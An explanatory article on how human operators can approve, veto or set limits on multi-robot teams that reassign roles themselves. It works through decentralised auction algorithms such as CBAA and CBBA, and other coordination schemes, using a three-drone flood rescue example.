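# Human oversight of robot teams that reassign their own roles

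## What happens when a robot team changes roles by itself, and what can a human control?

A multi-robot team is a group of drones, ground vehicles, boats or other robots that divide the work of one mission among themselves. Engineers build such teams for search and rescue, surveillance, environmental monitoring and the exploration of places too dangerous for people. The first division of work rarely lasts for the whole mission, because robots break down, batteries run low and new victims turn up. In many designs, the robots then reassign the work themselves by exchanging messages, while a human operator supervises from a distance and may have the right to allow or forbid some of what they do. But the operator needs time to decide, and the plan may have changed by the time the decision reaches the robots.

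### Tasks, roles and the central computer

A task is a single piece of work, such as photographing one roof. A role is a function a robot holds in the team for a time, such as searcher, radio relay or carrier. A searcher may finish a dozen tasks without changing roles. Designers like roles because they help robots specialise and can keep them out of each other's way, two benefits that *Multi-Agent Role Allocation* lists.

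Some robot teams fix roles more firmly than others. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested five robots on a mock lunar prospecting mission, with roles based on each robot's hardware. Three agile "scouts" explored, and two slower "scientists" followed with spectrometers and other instruments. The designers wanted at least two robots for every role so that the team could lose one without losing a whole function. In *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021), each robot can change roles at set intervals and works out its next role on board, using a model of the job that all the robots share. Human oversight is harder when roles can pass between robots mid-mission.

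Task allocation is deciding which robot does which task or holds which role. A reassignment is a change in that allocation during the mission, made here by the robots themselves unless the text says otherwise. Under centralised allocation, one computer gathers data from every robot, works out the plan and sends out orders. Under decentralised allocation, each robot computes its own part from its own data and its neighbours' messages, without a master computer. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) describes the trade-offs. A central planner can optimise over everything the team knows, but it concentrates communication, computation and authority at one node. Robots that decide locally can react faster and survive the loss of that node, but two of them may claim the same task if their information differs.

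Designers remove the central computer for two main reasons. First, a robot behind a hill or inside a collapsed building cannot receive orders from a base that its radio does not reach. Second, a team that takes every order from one machine stops working when that machine fails.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) argue in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* that missions on which lives depend need a central command node, with backup nodes and a mesh radio network to cover its weaknesses. They say decentralised control makes it virtually impossible for a person to take an active part in decisions. They base this claim on qualitative ratings of trends in earlier studies, with no new measurements. The claim also fits some teams better than others. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) distinguish swarms, whose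 overall behaviour emerges from local rules, from multi-robot systems whose members have explicit goals, make plans and take on different roles. If the robots keep an explicit record of who holds which role, the operator at least has something to approve or reject.

Many systems fall between the two extremes. The robots that Oberacker and colleagues fielded chose their own next objectives from a list that a mission control station kept for all of them. Most published methods for missions that change while under way still resolve conflicts centrally or in a hierarchy, or assume that every robot learns of each assignment immediately, according to *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026).

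### Three drones over a flooded district

In this example, three drones, A, B and C, are working over a flooded district. A and C can each reach B by radio but not each other, so messages between them have to go through B, whatever role B holds. There are three roles to fill. The carrier flies a rescue kit to a person cut off by the water and drops it. The relay holds its position and passes on radio traffic from the district. The searcher looks for more people. The drop is the only action that a later command cannot reverse. Each drone has a suitability score for each role, which could combine distance, battery charge and equipment. A higher score means a better fit.

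| Drone | Role 1: carrier | Role 2: relay | Role 3: searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 4 |

All three drones score highest as carrier. If each took its own best role, three kits would go to the same person and nobody would search. The team needs a conflict-free assignment, in which no two drones hold the same role. There are six ways to fill all three roles, and the best has C as carrier, A as relay and B as searcher (10 + 7 + 3 = 20). Two others tie for second place at 19. Both have C as searcher, with either A as carrier and B as relay (9 + 6 + 4) or B as carrier and A as relay (8 + 7 + 4). The drones can find the best assignment without a central computer if they announce their scores as bids and compare them with their neighbours' bids.

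Suppose C's motor fails. Two drones are left for three roles, and their highest possible total is 15, with A as carrier and B as relay (9 + 6) or the reverse (7 + 8). Either way, the search stops. Real teams have lost robots too. Oberacker and colleagues report that one of the five robots in the lunar trial failed completely, and the team, with a single operator, still finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks. *Behavior Tree Capabilities for Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation with Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2024) describes a smaller test with two wheeled robots, one of which failed briefly, and a drone that joined partway through. Repeated auctions adapted the allocation to both events and kept it valid throughout, although the simple auction did not always find the optimal one.

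New tasks also trigger reassignments, as a second stranded person would in the flood. *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* groups new tasks with the deployment of new robots and the removal of faulty ones, since each changes the amount of work relative to the number of robots.

Other triggers work only through the scores. If C's battery runs down and its carrier score drops from 10 to 6, the old allocation is worth 16 while the two alternatives are still worth 19, so carrying the kit becomes a job for A or B although nothing has broken. The two alternatives are tied, so a gust of wind that takes one point off A's score could decide between them. Scores can also change during normal operation. In the behaviour-tree test, the robots' bids depended mainly on distance, so they shifted as the robots moved. Where robots choose new roles at fixed intervals, a role can pass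 to another robot without any outside event.

The last trigger, a lost link, is awkward because the other robots cannot tell what has happened. If the radio between B and C drops out, A and B don't know whether C has crashed or has only lost contact, so they fill the carrier and relay roles between them. C is still flying and still has the highest carrier score it knows of, so it keeps carrying its kit. The team now has two carriers and no searcher. Lott and Honary built this kind of error into their simulator, where a robot that misses the news of a completed visit may waste a trip by going to the same target again. Over the flood, the error could use up a second rescue kit that somebody else needed.

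### Approval, veto and standing limits

The human operator supervises the drones rather than flying them by hand. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) use the established term supervisory control for work in which a person interacts with a computer from time to time, receiving feedback and giving commands. Keeping a human operator is useful because, as Kolling and colleagues point out, the operator can recognise where the automation falls short, may know things that the robots' sensors cannot pick up, and can tell the team that the mission's goals have changed.

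People can control such a team through approvals, vetoes and standing limits. With an approval, a proposed action does not start until a person says yes. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless a person says no. Standing limits let the robots act without asking, within bounds that people set before or during the mission. The operator of the flood team might require a yes before every drop, or let C announce its drop and allow twenty seconds for an objection, or rule out drops near power lines and leave the rest to the drones. If the operator does nothing, the drone keeps the kit under an approval rule but drops it under a veto rule.

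The classic way to order such arrangements is the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table below condenses the scale and adds a last column for the form of authority that goes with each step.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
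| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a selection of them | Chooses |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option; at level 5 it also carries it out after a yes | Approval |
| 6 | Suggests one option and carries it out when a limited time has passed | Veto within that time |
| 7–10 | Acts on its own; at level 7 it then informs the human, at level 10 it ignores the human | No say over the single action |

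Cummings and colleagues call levels 4 and 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a British industry code that has the same steps for vessels. A "Directed" vessel acts only on command or with permission, a "Delegated" vessel reports its intention and acts after a certain time unless the operator objects, and a "Monitored" vessel acts and then reports. The code also allows different levels for different functions aboard one craft, which suits the flood team well. The drones could swap the relay and searcher roles at level 7, while the drop stays at level 5.

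The scale has no separate level for standing limits. They apply in advance to a whole class of actions, so a team can run at level 7 within its limits and still have to stop and ask before going beyond them.

A second vocabulary, common in policy debates, describes a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In the definitions that Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich adopt, a person is in the loop if the system cannot proceed without that person's decision, and on the loop if the system can proceed alone while the person supervises and can alter what it does. Approval therefore puts the operator in the loop. Supervision on the loop can be synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory. In synchronous supervision, the operator watches and can intervene in real time, which is necessary for a veto. In asynchronous supervision, the operator reviews actions afterwards and can change only later ones. In anticipatory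 supervision, the operator sets constraints before the system begins to decide, as with standing limits.

Sources don't all use "human in the loop" the same way, though. The American Bureau of Shipping, whose scheme the National Academies also reproduce, includes the timed veto in this category. A system described as keeping a human in the loop may therefore need a person's approval before it acts, or it may act unless a person objects in time.

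The power to veto a computer's decision can give a human little control, as the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles showed in the Iraq war. The system ran at level 6, and operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues count the case as automation bias, the habit of relying on a computer's recommendation without checking it. They also mention confusing and often incorrect displays and poor training, so the short window was only one of several faults. Patriot operators did at least have only one proposal to judge at a time, and nothing in the account suggests that several machines were renegotiating it during those 15 seconds.

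In the lunar trial, a scout proposed rocks for closer study and the operator approved those they considered scientifically interesting. The robots then worked out which of them would take on each objective, although the operator could step in by changing the whole team's priorities, giving orders to one robot or driving it directly. Oberacker and colleagues separate a mission objective, such as analysing a rock, from the tasks that fulfil it, which depend on the robot that takes the objective on. A person who approves the objective has therefore not seen or approved the exact sequence of actions that will follow.

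### Two links, and what a yes or no binds

The human operator exercises all of this authority by radio, over an operator link that is separate from the team link the robots use among themselves. Research often covers only one of the two. Lott and Honary ran 112,500 core simulations under 25 communication conditions, but all of them concerned messages between robots, and the experiment had no operator. Kolling and colleagues treat the link between operator and swarm as a separate research question.

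The operator link and the team link can fail independently. If only the operator link fails, A, B and C keep coordinating their role changes, but the operator can't see them. The carrier then keeps the kit on board under an approval rule, perhaps while someone drowns, or drops it under a veto rule, perhaps on the wrong roof. If the team link breaks between B and C while the operator can still reach every drone, B and C may each have themselves recorded as the carrier and send the operator a request to drop a kit. The operator then has to notice that both requests concern the same person.

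Even when both links work, it can be unclear what an operator's approval or veto covers once the plan changes. Suppose the operator approves a drop by C, but C's battery then runs down and the carrier role passes to A. The approval may have covered delivery of a kit to that person by any drone, delivery only by C, or only the allocation on the screen when the operator pressed the button. On the first reading A may drop at once, and on the other two it has to ask again. A veto can be just as unclear. If the operator vetoes C's drop because the roof looks unsafe, and the software records only that C is no longer available as carrier, the remaining drones will respond as they would to any failure. They will give the role to the next best bidder, A, which will arrive over the same roof with its own kit. The operator's decision will then have lost its effect, even though no robot disobeyed and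 no message went missing.

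## How do robots agree on roles without a central controller?

In the flood example, the vetoed drop passed from C to A without a central computer to compare their scores. Drones can compare scores themselves by holding an auction without an auctioneer. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two such auctions. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) gives each robot at most one task or role, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) extends it to robots that each take on several tasks. In both, the robots bid independently and then use consensus, repeatedly exchanging values with their neighbours until they all hold the same winning bids. Much later work builds on CBBA, and Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026) still call it a cornerstone of the field in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*.

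### The problem the robots have to solve

The aim is to find the allocation with the highest total score. Write $c_{ij}$ for robot $i$'s score on task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ holds task $j$ and 0 if it does not. A team of $N_a$ robots facing $N_t$ tasks, where no robot can take more than $L_t$ of them, has to solve

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij}\le L_t, \quad \sum_{i} x_{ij}\le 1, \quad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

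The condition with $L_t$ keeps each robot within its capacity, and $\sum_i x_{ij}\le 1$ prevents two robots from taking the same task. The team can fill at most $N_{min} = \min(N_t, N_a L_t)$ tasks. The flood team has three roles and three drones that can each hold one role, so $N_{min}$ is 3.

A person can check the flood team's six allocations by hand, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly in larger teams. Once a robot takes several tasks, its score for one also depends on the others, since a roof on the way to another adds little flying. Johnson (2012), in *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, a master's thesis supervised by How at MIT, advises against aiming for the optimum in most cases, because computing it is infeasible for any problem of significant size and the scores are often only approximations anyway. CBAA and CBBA are therefore greedy. They settle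 the best single match available, then the next best, without checking whether a worse first match would have allowed a better overall plan.

### CBAA over the flood, round by round

Each drone keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard for each role, and CBAA runs in rounds of two phases. In the bidding phase, a drone without a role looks for roles where its own score beats the bid on its list. It claims the one where it scores highest and enters that score as its bid. A drone that already holds a role does not bid. In the consensus phase, neighbours exchange lists and every drone keeps the highest value for each role:

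$$y_{ij} \leftarrow \max_{k}\, y_{kj}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the entry for role $j$ on drone $i$'s list, and $k$ runs over drone $i$ and its neighbours. A drone gives up a role if a higher bid overwrites its own. A fixed rule settles ties, for instance by favouring the lower-numbered drone.

A and C can each communicate only with B. The table shows each drone's list after each round, in the order carrier, relay, searcher. A dash means the drone has received no bid for that role.

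| Round | New bids | A's list | B's list | C's list | Roles claimed after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C bid 9, 8 and 10 for carrier | 9, –, – | 10, –, – | 10, –, – | A carrier, C carrier |
| 2 | B bids 6 for relay | 10, 6, – | 10, 6, – | 10, 6, – | B relay, C carrier |
| 3 | A bids 7 for relay | 10, 7, – | 10, 7, – | 10, 6, – | A relay, C carrier |
| 4 | B bids 3 for searcher | 10, 7, 3 | 10, 7, 3 | 10, 7, 3 | A relay, B searcher, C carrier |

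In round 1, B receives carrier bids of 9 from A and 10 from C, both higher than its own 8, so it drops out. A receives only B's bid, so A and C both list themselves as the carrier. In round 2, B claims the relay role and passes C's bid of 10 to A, which gives up the carrier role because it bid only 9. A's relay bid of 7 then beats B's 6, so B loses that role in round 3. B claims the searcher role in round 4 with a bid of 3. C would score 4 as searcher but doesn't bid because it already has a role. The team settles on a total score of 20, the highest possible.

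Anyone who checked the claims before round 4 would have seen a plan that later changed. After round 1 there were two carriers, and after round 3 C's list still showed 6 as the winning bid for relay, although B had already lost the role. No drone can tell from its own list that the bidding is over. The original CBBA therefore had each robot continue until it had received no new messages for a set number of rounds, according to *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies a version of the algorithm to satellites. A team that asks for human approval needs a similar stopping rule, or the operator may get duplicate requests even when every link works.

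### Several tasks per robot

In CBBA (the consensus-based bundle algorithm), a search robot with a dozen roofs to photograph keeps two lists of them. The bundle lists its tasks in the order it added them, and the path lists the same tasks in the order it will do them. To bid on a new task, the robot tries it at every position in its path and bids the most that the task could add to its total score. Among the tasks where its bid beats the highest bid it has received from other robots, it takes the one with its highest bid. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks.

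In the version Johnson describes, adding a new task cannot change the times of tasks already in a robot's path. Without this restriction, a robot could indefinitely postpone an old task in favor of more valuable ones while the rest of the team relied on it to do the old one. The restriction reduces efficiency somewhat, but it lets the other robots depend on a bid.

The consensus phase needs more than the maximum rule because bids can become outdated. Suppose a drone bids on roof 3 assuming it will fly there from roof 2. If another drone outbids it for roof 2, the first drone's bid for roof 3 is out of date. CBBA makes the drone release the lost task and everything it added to its bundle afterwards, then bid again. Some winning bids may therefore fall, and a rule that always kept the maximum would restore withdrawn bids.

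For this reason, each robot sends three lists: the winning bids, the winners' names, and timestamps showing when it last had news of each team-mate, directly or through others. For each task, the receiver updates its entry to match the sender's, resets it to "no winner", or leaves it unchanged. The table gives the main cases from Johnson's thesis.

| Winner on the sender's list | Winner on the receiver's list | What the receiver does |
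|---|---|---|
| Sender | Receiver | Updates if the sender's bid is higher, otherwise leaves |
| Sender | Nobody | Updates |
| Receiver | Receiver | Leaves |
| Receiver | Sender | Resets |
| A third robot | Receiver | Updates if the third robot's bid is higher and the sender has newer news of that robot |
| A third robot | The same third robot | Updates if the sender has newer news of it |
| Nobody | Sender | Updates, which clears the entry |

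The reset applies when two robots each list the other as the winner of a task. Neither is claiming the task, so the receiving robot clears the entry and reopens the task for bids.

### What the algorithms guarantee

Choi and colleagues proved that both algorithms end in a conflict-free assignment if the scores have diminishing marginal gains. This means that taking on one task may never make another task more valuable to the same robot:

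$$c_{ij}(p_i) \ge c_{ij}(p_i \oplus m)$$

where $p_i$ is the robot's path and $p_i \oplus m$ is the same path with task $m$ added. Many search missions satisfy the condition. If reaching a victim after $t$ minutes is worth $\lambda^t R$, with $\lambda$ below 1, an extra stop on the way can only delay the robot and lower the score. The condition fails when tasks help each other. If a drone can pick up a fresh battery on one roof, for example, the roofs beyond it become worth more. The flood team satisfies the condition automatically, because no drone holds a second role that could raise its score for the first.

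Auctions that break the condition may never settle. Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, tested a general model of these auctions with Alloy, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a small system for one that violates a stated property. Even when the robots followed the protocol correctly, the allocation could oscillate if their scores lacked diminishing gains and they released and rebid for the later items in their bundles. Johnson reports that a robot can still use scores that break the condition as long as the bids it announces to others obey it. The satellite version "warps" its bids this way because the optimiser that schedules each satellite's observations does not always produce diminishing gains.

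On a connected, unchanging network, the robots need at most $N_{min} \times D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network diameter, the largest number of hops a message needs between any two robots. For the flood team the limit is 3 × 2 = 6 rounds, and it needed four. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2019) summarises the proof. No robot can beat the highest bid in the team, so after $D$ rounds every robot has it on its list and keeps it. The best bid among the remaining robots and tasks then spreads in the same way, and so on until the team has filled every task it can. The result is the same as if one computer had collected all the scores and repeatedly picked the best remaining match. In the flood, C's 10 took two rounds to reach A, but B's final bid reached both other drones in one round because B sits between them.

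If the robots' information is accurate, the resulting plan is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. The flood team happened to find the best plan, but greedy choices can do much worse. For example, if drone P scores 10 as carrier and 9 as relay, while drone Q scores 9 as carrier and 1 as relay, the auction makes P the carrier for a total of 11. Swapping the roles would give 18. Results are usually better than the guaranteed half. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier work that measured CBBA's performance at about 93% of the optimum.

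Radio links between moving robots come and go, but a weaker condition is enough for convergence on such a network. Over every stretch of some fixed number of rounds, the links that worked at least once must together connect the whole team. If B reaches A in one round and C only in the next, bids still get across, but more slowly. If C loses contact permanently, the condition fails, and the team can again end up with two carriers.

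The drones can agree on roles without sharing one picture of the flood, because they compare only their bids, not the maps, wind readings and battery estimates behind them. Suppose A misjudges its distance from the stranded person and bids 11 for carrier instead of 9. The auction still ends without conflict, with A as carrier, B as relay and C as searcher. The bids in the drones' lists add up to 21, but the plan is really worth 19, one less than the best plan. Agreement among the robots is therefore no evidence that the plan is good, and an operator who sees three matching lists still has to ask how the bids were calculated.

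The robots have to mean the same thing by each task. If drones A and C record the same person's position slightly differently, they may list two people on two roofs. Each can then win a separate delivery, and the assignment will count as conflict-free even though two kits are on their way to one person.

### Auctions without a common clock

CBBA was designed to run without a central computer, but its rounds assume that all robots exchange lists at the same moment. Johnson describes several attempts to arrange this in a real network. One had the whole team exchange lists at a shared, regular interval. When the interval was too long, robots that had finished their calculations sat idle, and when it was too short, slower robots missed the exchange. Another attempt had every robot wait until it had heard from all the others, but then the whole team could get stuck waiting for one that had gone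 out of range. CBBA performed as its designers had expected only when communication was very reliable.

Asynchronous CBBA lets each robot work to its own schedule. One process on the robot listens continuously for messages and resolves conflicting claims, while a second rebuilds the bundle when there is new information to act on. The first process also receives messages from supervising users, so their instructions can reach the auction by the same route as bids. In CBBA, timestamps record when a robot last had news of a teammate, which is a poor guide to the age of a particular bid if messages arrive out of order. The asynchronous version instead marks each winning bid with the time it was made or last confirmed.

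Johnson and colleagues tested how quickly such a team finishes negotiating. With eight robots, up to five tasks each and 35 tasks released together, the robots exchanged 956 messages, most of them within about a tenth of a second, and then stopped. In a second test, the robots started with 10 tasks and received another every 0.2 seconds. Each new task set off about 50 messages, which ended before the next task arrived. When tasks arrived every 0.05 seconds, the message load stayed stable, but the messages almost never stopped, so there was hardly a moment when the whole team had finished negotiating.

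In such conditions each robot has to judge for itself when its part of the plan is ready. Asynchronous CBBA uses separation time, the longest gap that normally occurs between two pieces of relevant news. A robot that has heard nothing relevant for longer than that assumes its tasks are settled and starts work, even if others are still bidding. Separation time hardly varied with the number of robots or tasks in tests, which makes it a practical signal. However, the silence only shows that a robot's tasks are probably settled, and Johnson writes that more robust ways of deciding when to start are still needed. Such a team may never have a single finished plan to show an operator, only the tasks that each robot considers settled.

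Negotiation also uses radio capacity, which Aznar and colleagues describe as a potential bottleneck for large teams and low-bandwidth links. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) had robots broadcast only when their bid or winner information changed, instead of in every round. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that this method reduces communication by 52% while producing equivalent allocations. For CBAA in their benchmark, Lott and Honary similarly had robots transmit only the entries that had changed.

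### How robots reopen a settled plan

Robots tend to keep their roles once an auction has settled. When C's battery runs down, CBAA's maximum rule keeps C's old bid of 10 on all three lists, where it continues to block A and B. In asynchronous CBBA, too, a robot drops a task only if it is outbid or replans. The role changes in the flood example therefore need something to reopen the bidding, such as a release message from C. An old release that arrives late could wipe out a valid new claim, so Lott and Honary's version clears an entry only if it matches the ownership that the sender is giving up. A crashed drone cannot send a release, so the others need some rule for deciding that it is gone.

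A single robot can replan while its team-mates carry on. In what Johnson and colleagues call an asynchronous replan, a robot whose situation has changed sharply drops its whole bundle of tasks and rebuilds it. This suits events that matter only locally, such as a new task next to a remote robot. The old framework would have required the entire team to replan from the beginning.

When a new task could go to any of several robots, the team has to choose how much of its existing plan to reopen. If it reopens nothing, each robot bids only for the new task and the team agrees in about $D$ rounds, but a robot with a full bundle cannot bid even if it is the closest. A full reset lets that robot bid, but one new task may then change the entire allocation, and the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the number of tasks times $D$.

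Buckman and colleagues propose partial replanning, which reopens only the tasks with the lowest winning bids. The auction assigned those tasks last, so the earlier agreements can stand. If robots released random tasks or their highest-bid tasks, the bids in a bundle would no longer decline from first to last, and the team could fail to reach a conflict-free plan. Each robot can release its own few lowest-bid tasks, or the team can release the lowest-bid tasks across all robots. Only the team-wide version has a better worst case than a full reset, and only if the team had already agreed on a plan before the new task arrived. The number of rounds then grows with the number of released tasks multiplied by $D$.

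Buckman and colleagues simulated eight drones with 80 places to visit, added eight new tasks one at a time, and repeated this in 100 random layouts. Both versions of partial replanning began by releasing 24 tasks. Releasing tasks chosen across the whole team led to agreement in fewer rounds than releasing tasks from each robot's own bundle, which in some runs took as long as a full reset. Partial replanning also produced better scores than releasing no tasks, and its scores were generally close to those of a full reset.

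A designer can also work backwards from a time limit to the number of tasks the robots can release. If their communication network has diameter $d$, each round of communication takes $\Delta$ seconds, and the group has to settle within $t$ seconds, it can release about $t/(d\Delta)$ tasks. With a limit of two seconds, a diameter of four and a tenth of a second per round, it can release about five.

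In the flood, all three drones already hold roles when a second stranded person is found, so none can bid for the second delivery without a reset. This example assumes that each drone scores the same for the second delivery as for the first. If the team releases only its lowest winning bid, B's 3 for searching, B takes the second delivery with a score of 8. After a full reset, the auction would assign the deliveries to C and A, and the relay to B. Both plans score 25 (10 + 7 + 8 and 10 + 9 + 6) and leave no drone searching. But partial replanning changes only one drone's role, compared with two under a full reset, so an operator who had approved the earlier plan would have less to check.

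### Waiting for several tasks before replanning

Another way to reduce replanning is to release new tasks to the robots in batches. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots that had to visit 50 places, 42 of which became known only during the mission. They compared immediate release with batches of two, four or eight tasks, and with batches of four that went out early if the oldest task had waited 10 seconds. The simulations covered three task arrival rates and four allocation methods, including CBAA and asynchronous CBBA.

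Releasing tasks in batches, rather than immediately, reduced both the number of times the robots ran their allocation software and the total computing time in roughly two thirds of the comparisons. But batching also delayed tasks, especially when they were rare. At the lowest rate, about one new task every 13 seconds, batches of four added 20 to 24 seconds to the average time from a task's appearance to its completion, most of it spent waiting for the batch to fill. In a flood, that delay could matter more than the computing time saved.

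With CBAA, batches of four cut computing time by 29% at the lowest arrival rate but raised it by 23% at the highest, where the robots ran the allocation software more often and each run took longer. The 10-second limit sometimes gave a better compromise between computing time and completion time. With Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC), in which each robot drafts a plan for the whole team from the information it has received, the limit cut computing time by 19% at the highest arrival rate and added only 1.4 seconds to the average completion time.

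The same simulations showed a weakness in asynchronous CBBA. Of 3,000 missions in which computation took time, 60 did not finish, and 59 of those used asynchronous CBBA and stopped making progress. When computation was simulated as instantaneous, all 3,000 finished. Every message arrived in both sets of missions, so processing delays on the robots were apparently enough to stall this implementation. The formal guarantee for asynchronous CBBA assumes a static environment, but in these missions tasks kept arriving while the robots worked.

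Slow processors can also make batching worthwhile. Lott and Honary repeated some of the missions with the allocation software running on small microcontrollers like those in hobby robots. The robots stood still while calculating, so frequent replanning delayed the work. In four matched missions with HIPC and a medium arrival rate, batches of four reduced computing time by 60% and cut average completion time from 62 to 38 seconds. On a much faster computer, the same batches made completion 28% slower.

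## Do all methods produce a plan that a person can inspect?

Once a CBBA auction has settled, the robots' lists form a plan. Before the drone sets off, an operator with a working link could read them to see which robot will carry the rescue kit. Other ways of changing roles leave less to read. Some produce a plan that every robot holds, some produce only rules, and some produce nothing beyond the robots' current actions. An operator can refuse a role in advance only if the allocation exists before the robots act on it. Refusing is also risky if nobody can tell what the other robots will do next.

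### Commitments announced to the team

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a general model of teamwork for software agents such as simulated helicopter pilots. Hand-written coordination rules had repeatedly failed in earlier exercises. In one, a lone scout flew into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM instead makes the agents commit explicitly to each team action. A leader broadcasts the proposed action, the members confirm in turn, and the action starts once all have confirmed. No member may then drop it until the whole team knows that it is finished, impossible or no longer relevant.

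The plan also records how roles depend on each other, so agents can work out when the loss of one role stops the whole action. To fill that role, they find members with the right capabilities, rule out any whose current duties are critical, announce the substitution to the team, and delete the substitute's old duties. If C crashed over the flood and everyone depended on A as relay, the agents would rule out A. B would announce that it was taking over as carrier and would give up the search.

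An operator could see the commitments and each announced substitution. In the theory behind STEAM, one member's refusal blocks a joint commitment, but in STEAM itself a member that disagrees follows the leader. To give the operator a veto, a designer would therefore have to make the operator the leader or add a human confirmation that the leader cannot override. Tambe argues that a substitution has no global side-effects, because it applies only within one team action and the agents check for critical conflicts first. If so, the effect of refusing a substitute is fairly predictable, though it can be drastic. If the operator refused B, no eligible carrier would remain and the delivery would fail. For the simulated helicopters, a complete failure meant returning to base.

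Listening to the agents' radio traffic would not be enough to follow such a mission. To save messages, a STEAM agent reports the end of an action only if

$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that its team-mates don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the confusion that would result, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Pilots flying together in good visibility do not report reaching each waypoint. An operator far away cannot see the waypoint, so the designer would have to count the operator's ignorance in $\tau$ as well.

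### The whole plan on every robot

In implicit coordination, each robot computes a plan for the entire team, takes its own role from it, and assumes that the others have computed the same plan. HIPC, one of the methods in the batching simulations, works this way. When each robot needs one role, the robots can use the Hungarian method, a standard procedure that finds the assignment with the highest total score without trying every combination. In a distributed version, each robot works on the part of the score table it knows and exchanges partial solutions with its neighbours until all the robots hold the same best assignment.

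The method can be understood as putting a price on each role. Over the flood, suitable prices are 5 for carrier, 3 for relay and 0 for searcher. After subtracting these prices, A, B and C can get at most 4, 3 and 5 points respectively from any role. No allocation can therefore be worth more than 20 points, which is the sum of those 12 points and the 8 points of prices. Making C the carrier, A the relay and B the searcher reaches exactly 20, so an operator could see the plan with a short proof that it is the best one for the scores given.

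The operator could refuse any pairing of robot and role, and the software could compute the consequences before sending the refusal. For example, if the operator bars B from searching, the two best remaining plans are each worth 19. Both make C the searcher, but one gives the kit to A and the other gives it to B. Refusing the most harmless role in the plan therefore changes which drone makes the irreversible drop. In the CBAA auction from the previous section, the same refusal would leave C as carrier and A as relay, with nobody searching.

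These predictions hold only while the robots calculate from the same data. Suppose C's carrier score falls from 10 to 6 because of its battery, but A and B still have the old value. C computes a plan in which it searches, while A and B compute the old plan, in which A relays and B searches. The team then has two searchers and no carrier. An operator who inspected only one drone's copy would miss the problem, because each plan is complete and free of conflicts on its own.

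### Rules agreed before the mission

Robots can also switch roles with little or no communication if they have agreed on the rules in advance. Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, called these rules a locker-room agreement. They developed the idea for teams whose members can communicate freely at intervals but must act on their own in between, as in robot soccer. As Stone (1998) describes it, the agreement defines roles and the protocols for switching among them, groups the roles into formations, and adds set-plays, which are multi-step plans for specific situations. The simulated soccer team CMUnited-98 used such an agreement to carry out prepared plans after the ball went dead, according to *Locker-Room Agreement*.

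Here an operator could read all the rules before launch and remove a formation or a switching rule, thereby setting a standing limit. During the mission, there may be no proposal to inspect. The operator could predict a switch by applying the rules to what a robot perceives, but only if the operator also receives that information.

Refusing a role change in the middle of the mission can also leave a role unfilled. Suppose the flood team has a rule that the drone nearest the relay position takes over if the relay falls silent for a minute. If the operator tells B not to switch, and A doesn't hear about it, A will go on assuming that B has taken the role. Rules can also cause trouble without human intervention, when small changes on the field make robots swap roles back and forth. McMillen and Veloso (2006) designed a role assignment method for four-legged soccer robots to resist this oscillation.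 Operators have difficulty checking a role that keeps switching, because what they see may be out of date within seconds.

### Taking over without a plan

ALLIANCE, an architecture for small and medium-sized teams of different robots, computes no allocation in advance. As Parker (1998), in *ALLIANCE*, explains, each robot broadcasts what it is currently doing and decides alone what to do next. For each task it keeps a number called its motivation, which starts at zero and follows

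$$m_{ij}(t) = \left[m_{ij}(t-1) + r_{ij}(t)\right] g_{ij}(t)$$

Here $m_{ij}(t)$ is robot $i$'s motivation for task $j$ at time $t$, and $r_{ij}(t)$ is its impatience, the amount by which the motivation grows. When the motivation crosses a threshold, the robot starts the task. The factor $g_{ij}(t)$ is normally 1. It becomes 0, which resets the motivation, if the task no longer needs doing, the robot is busy with another task, a team-mate has just announced for the first time that it has started the task, or the robot gives the task up.

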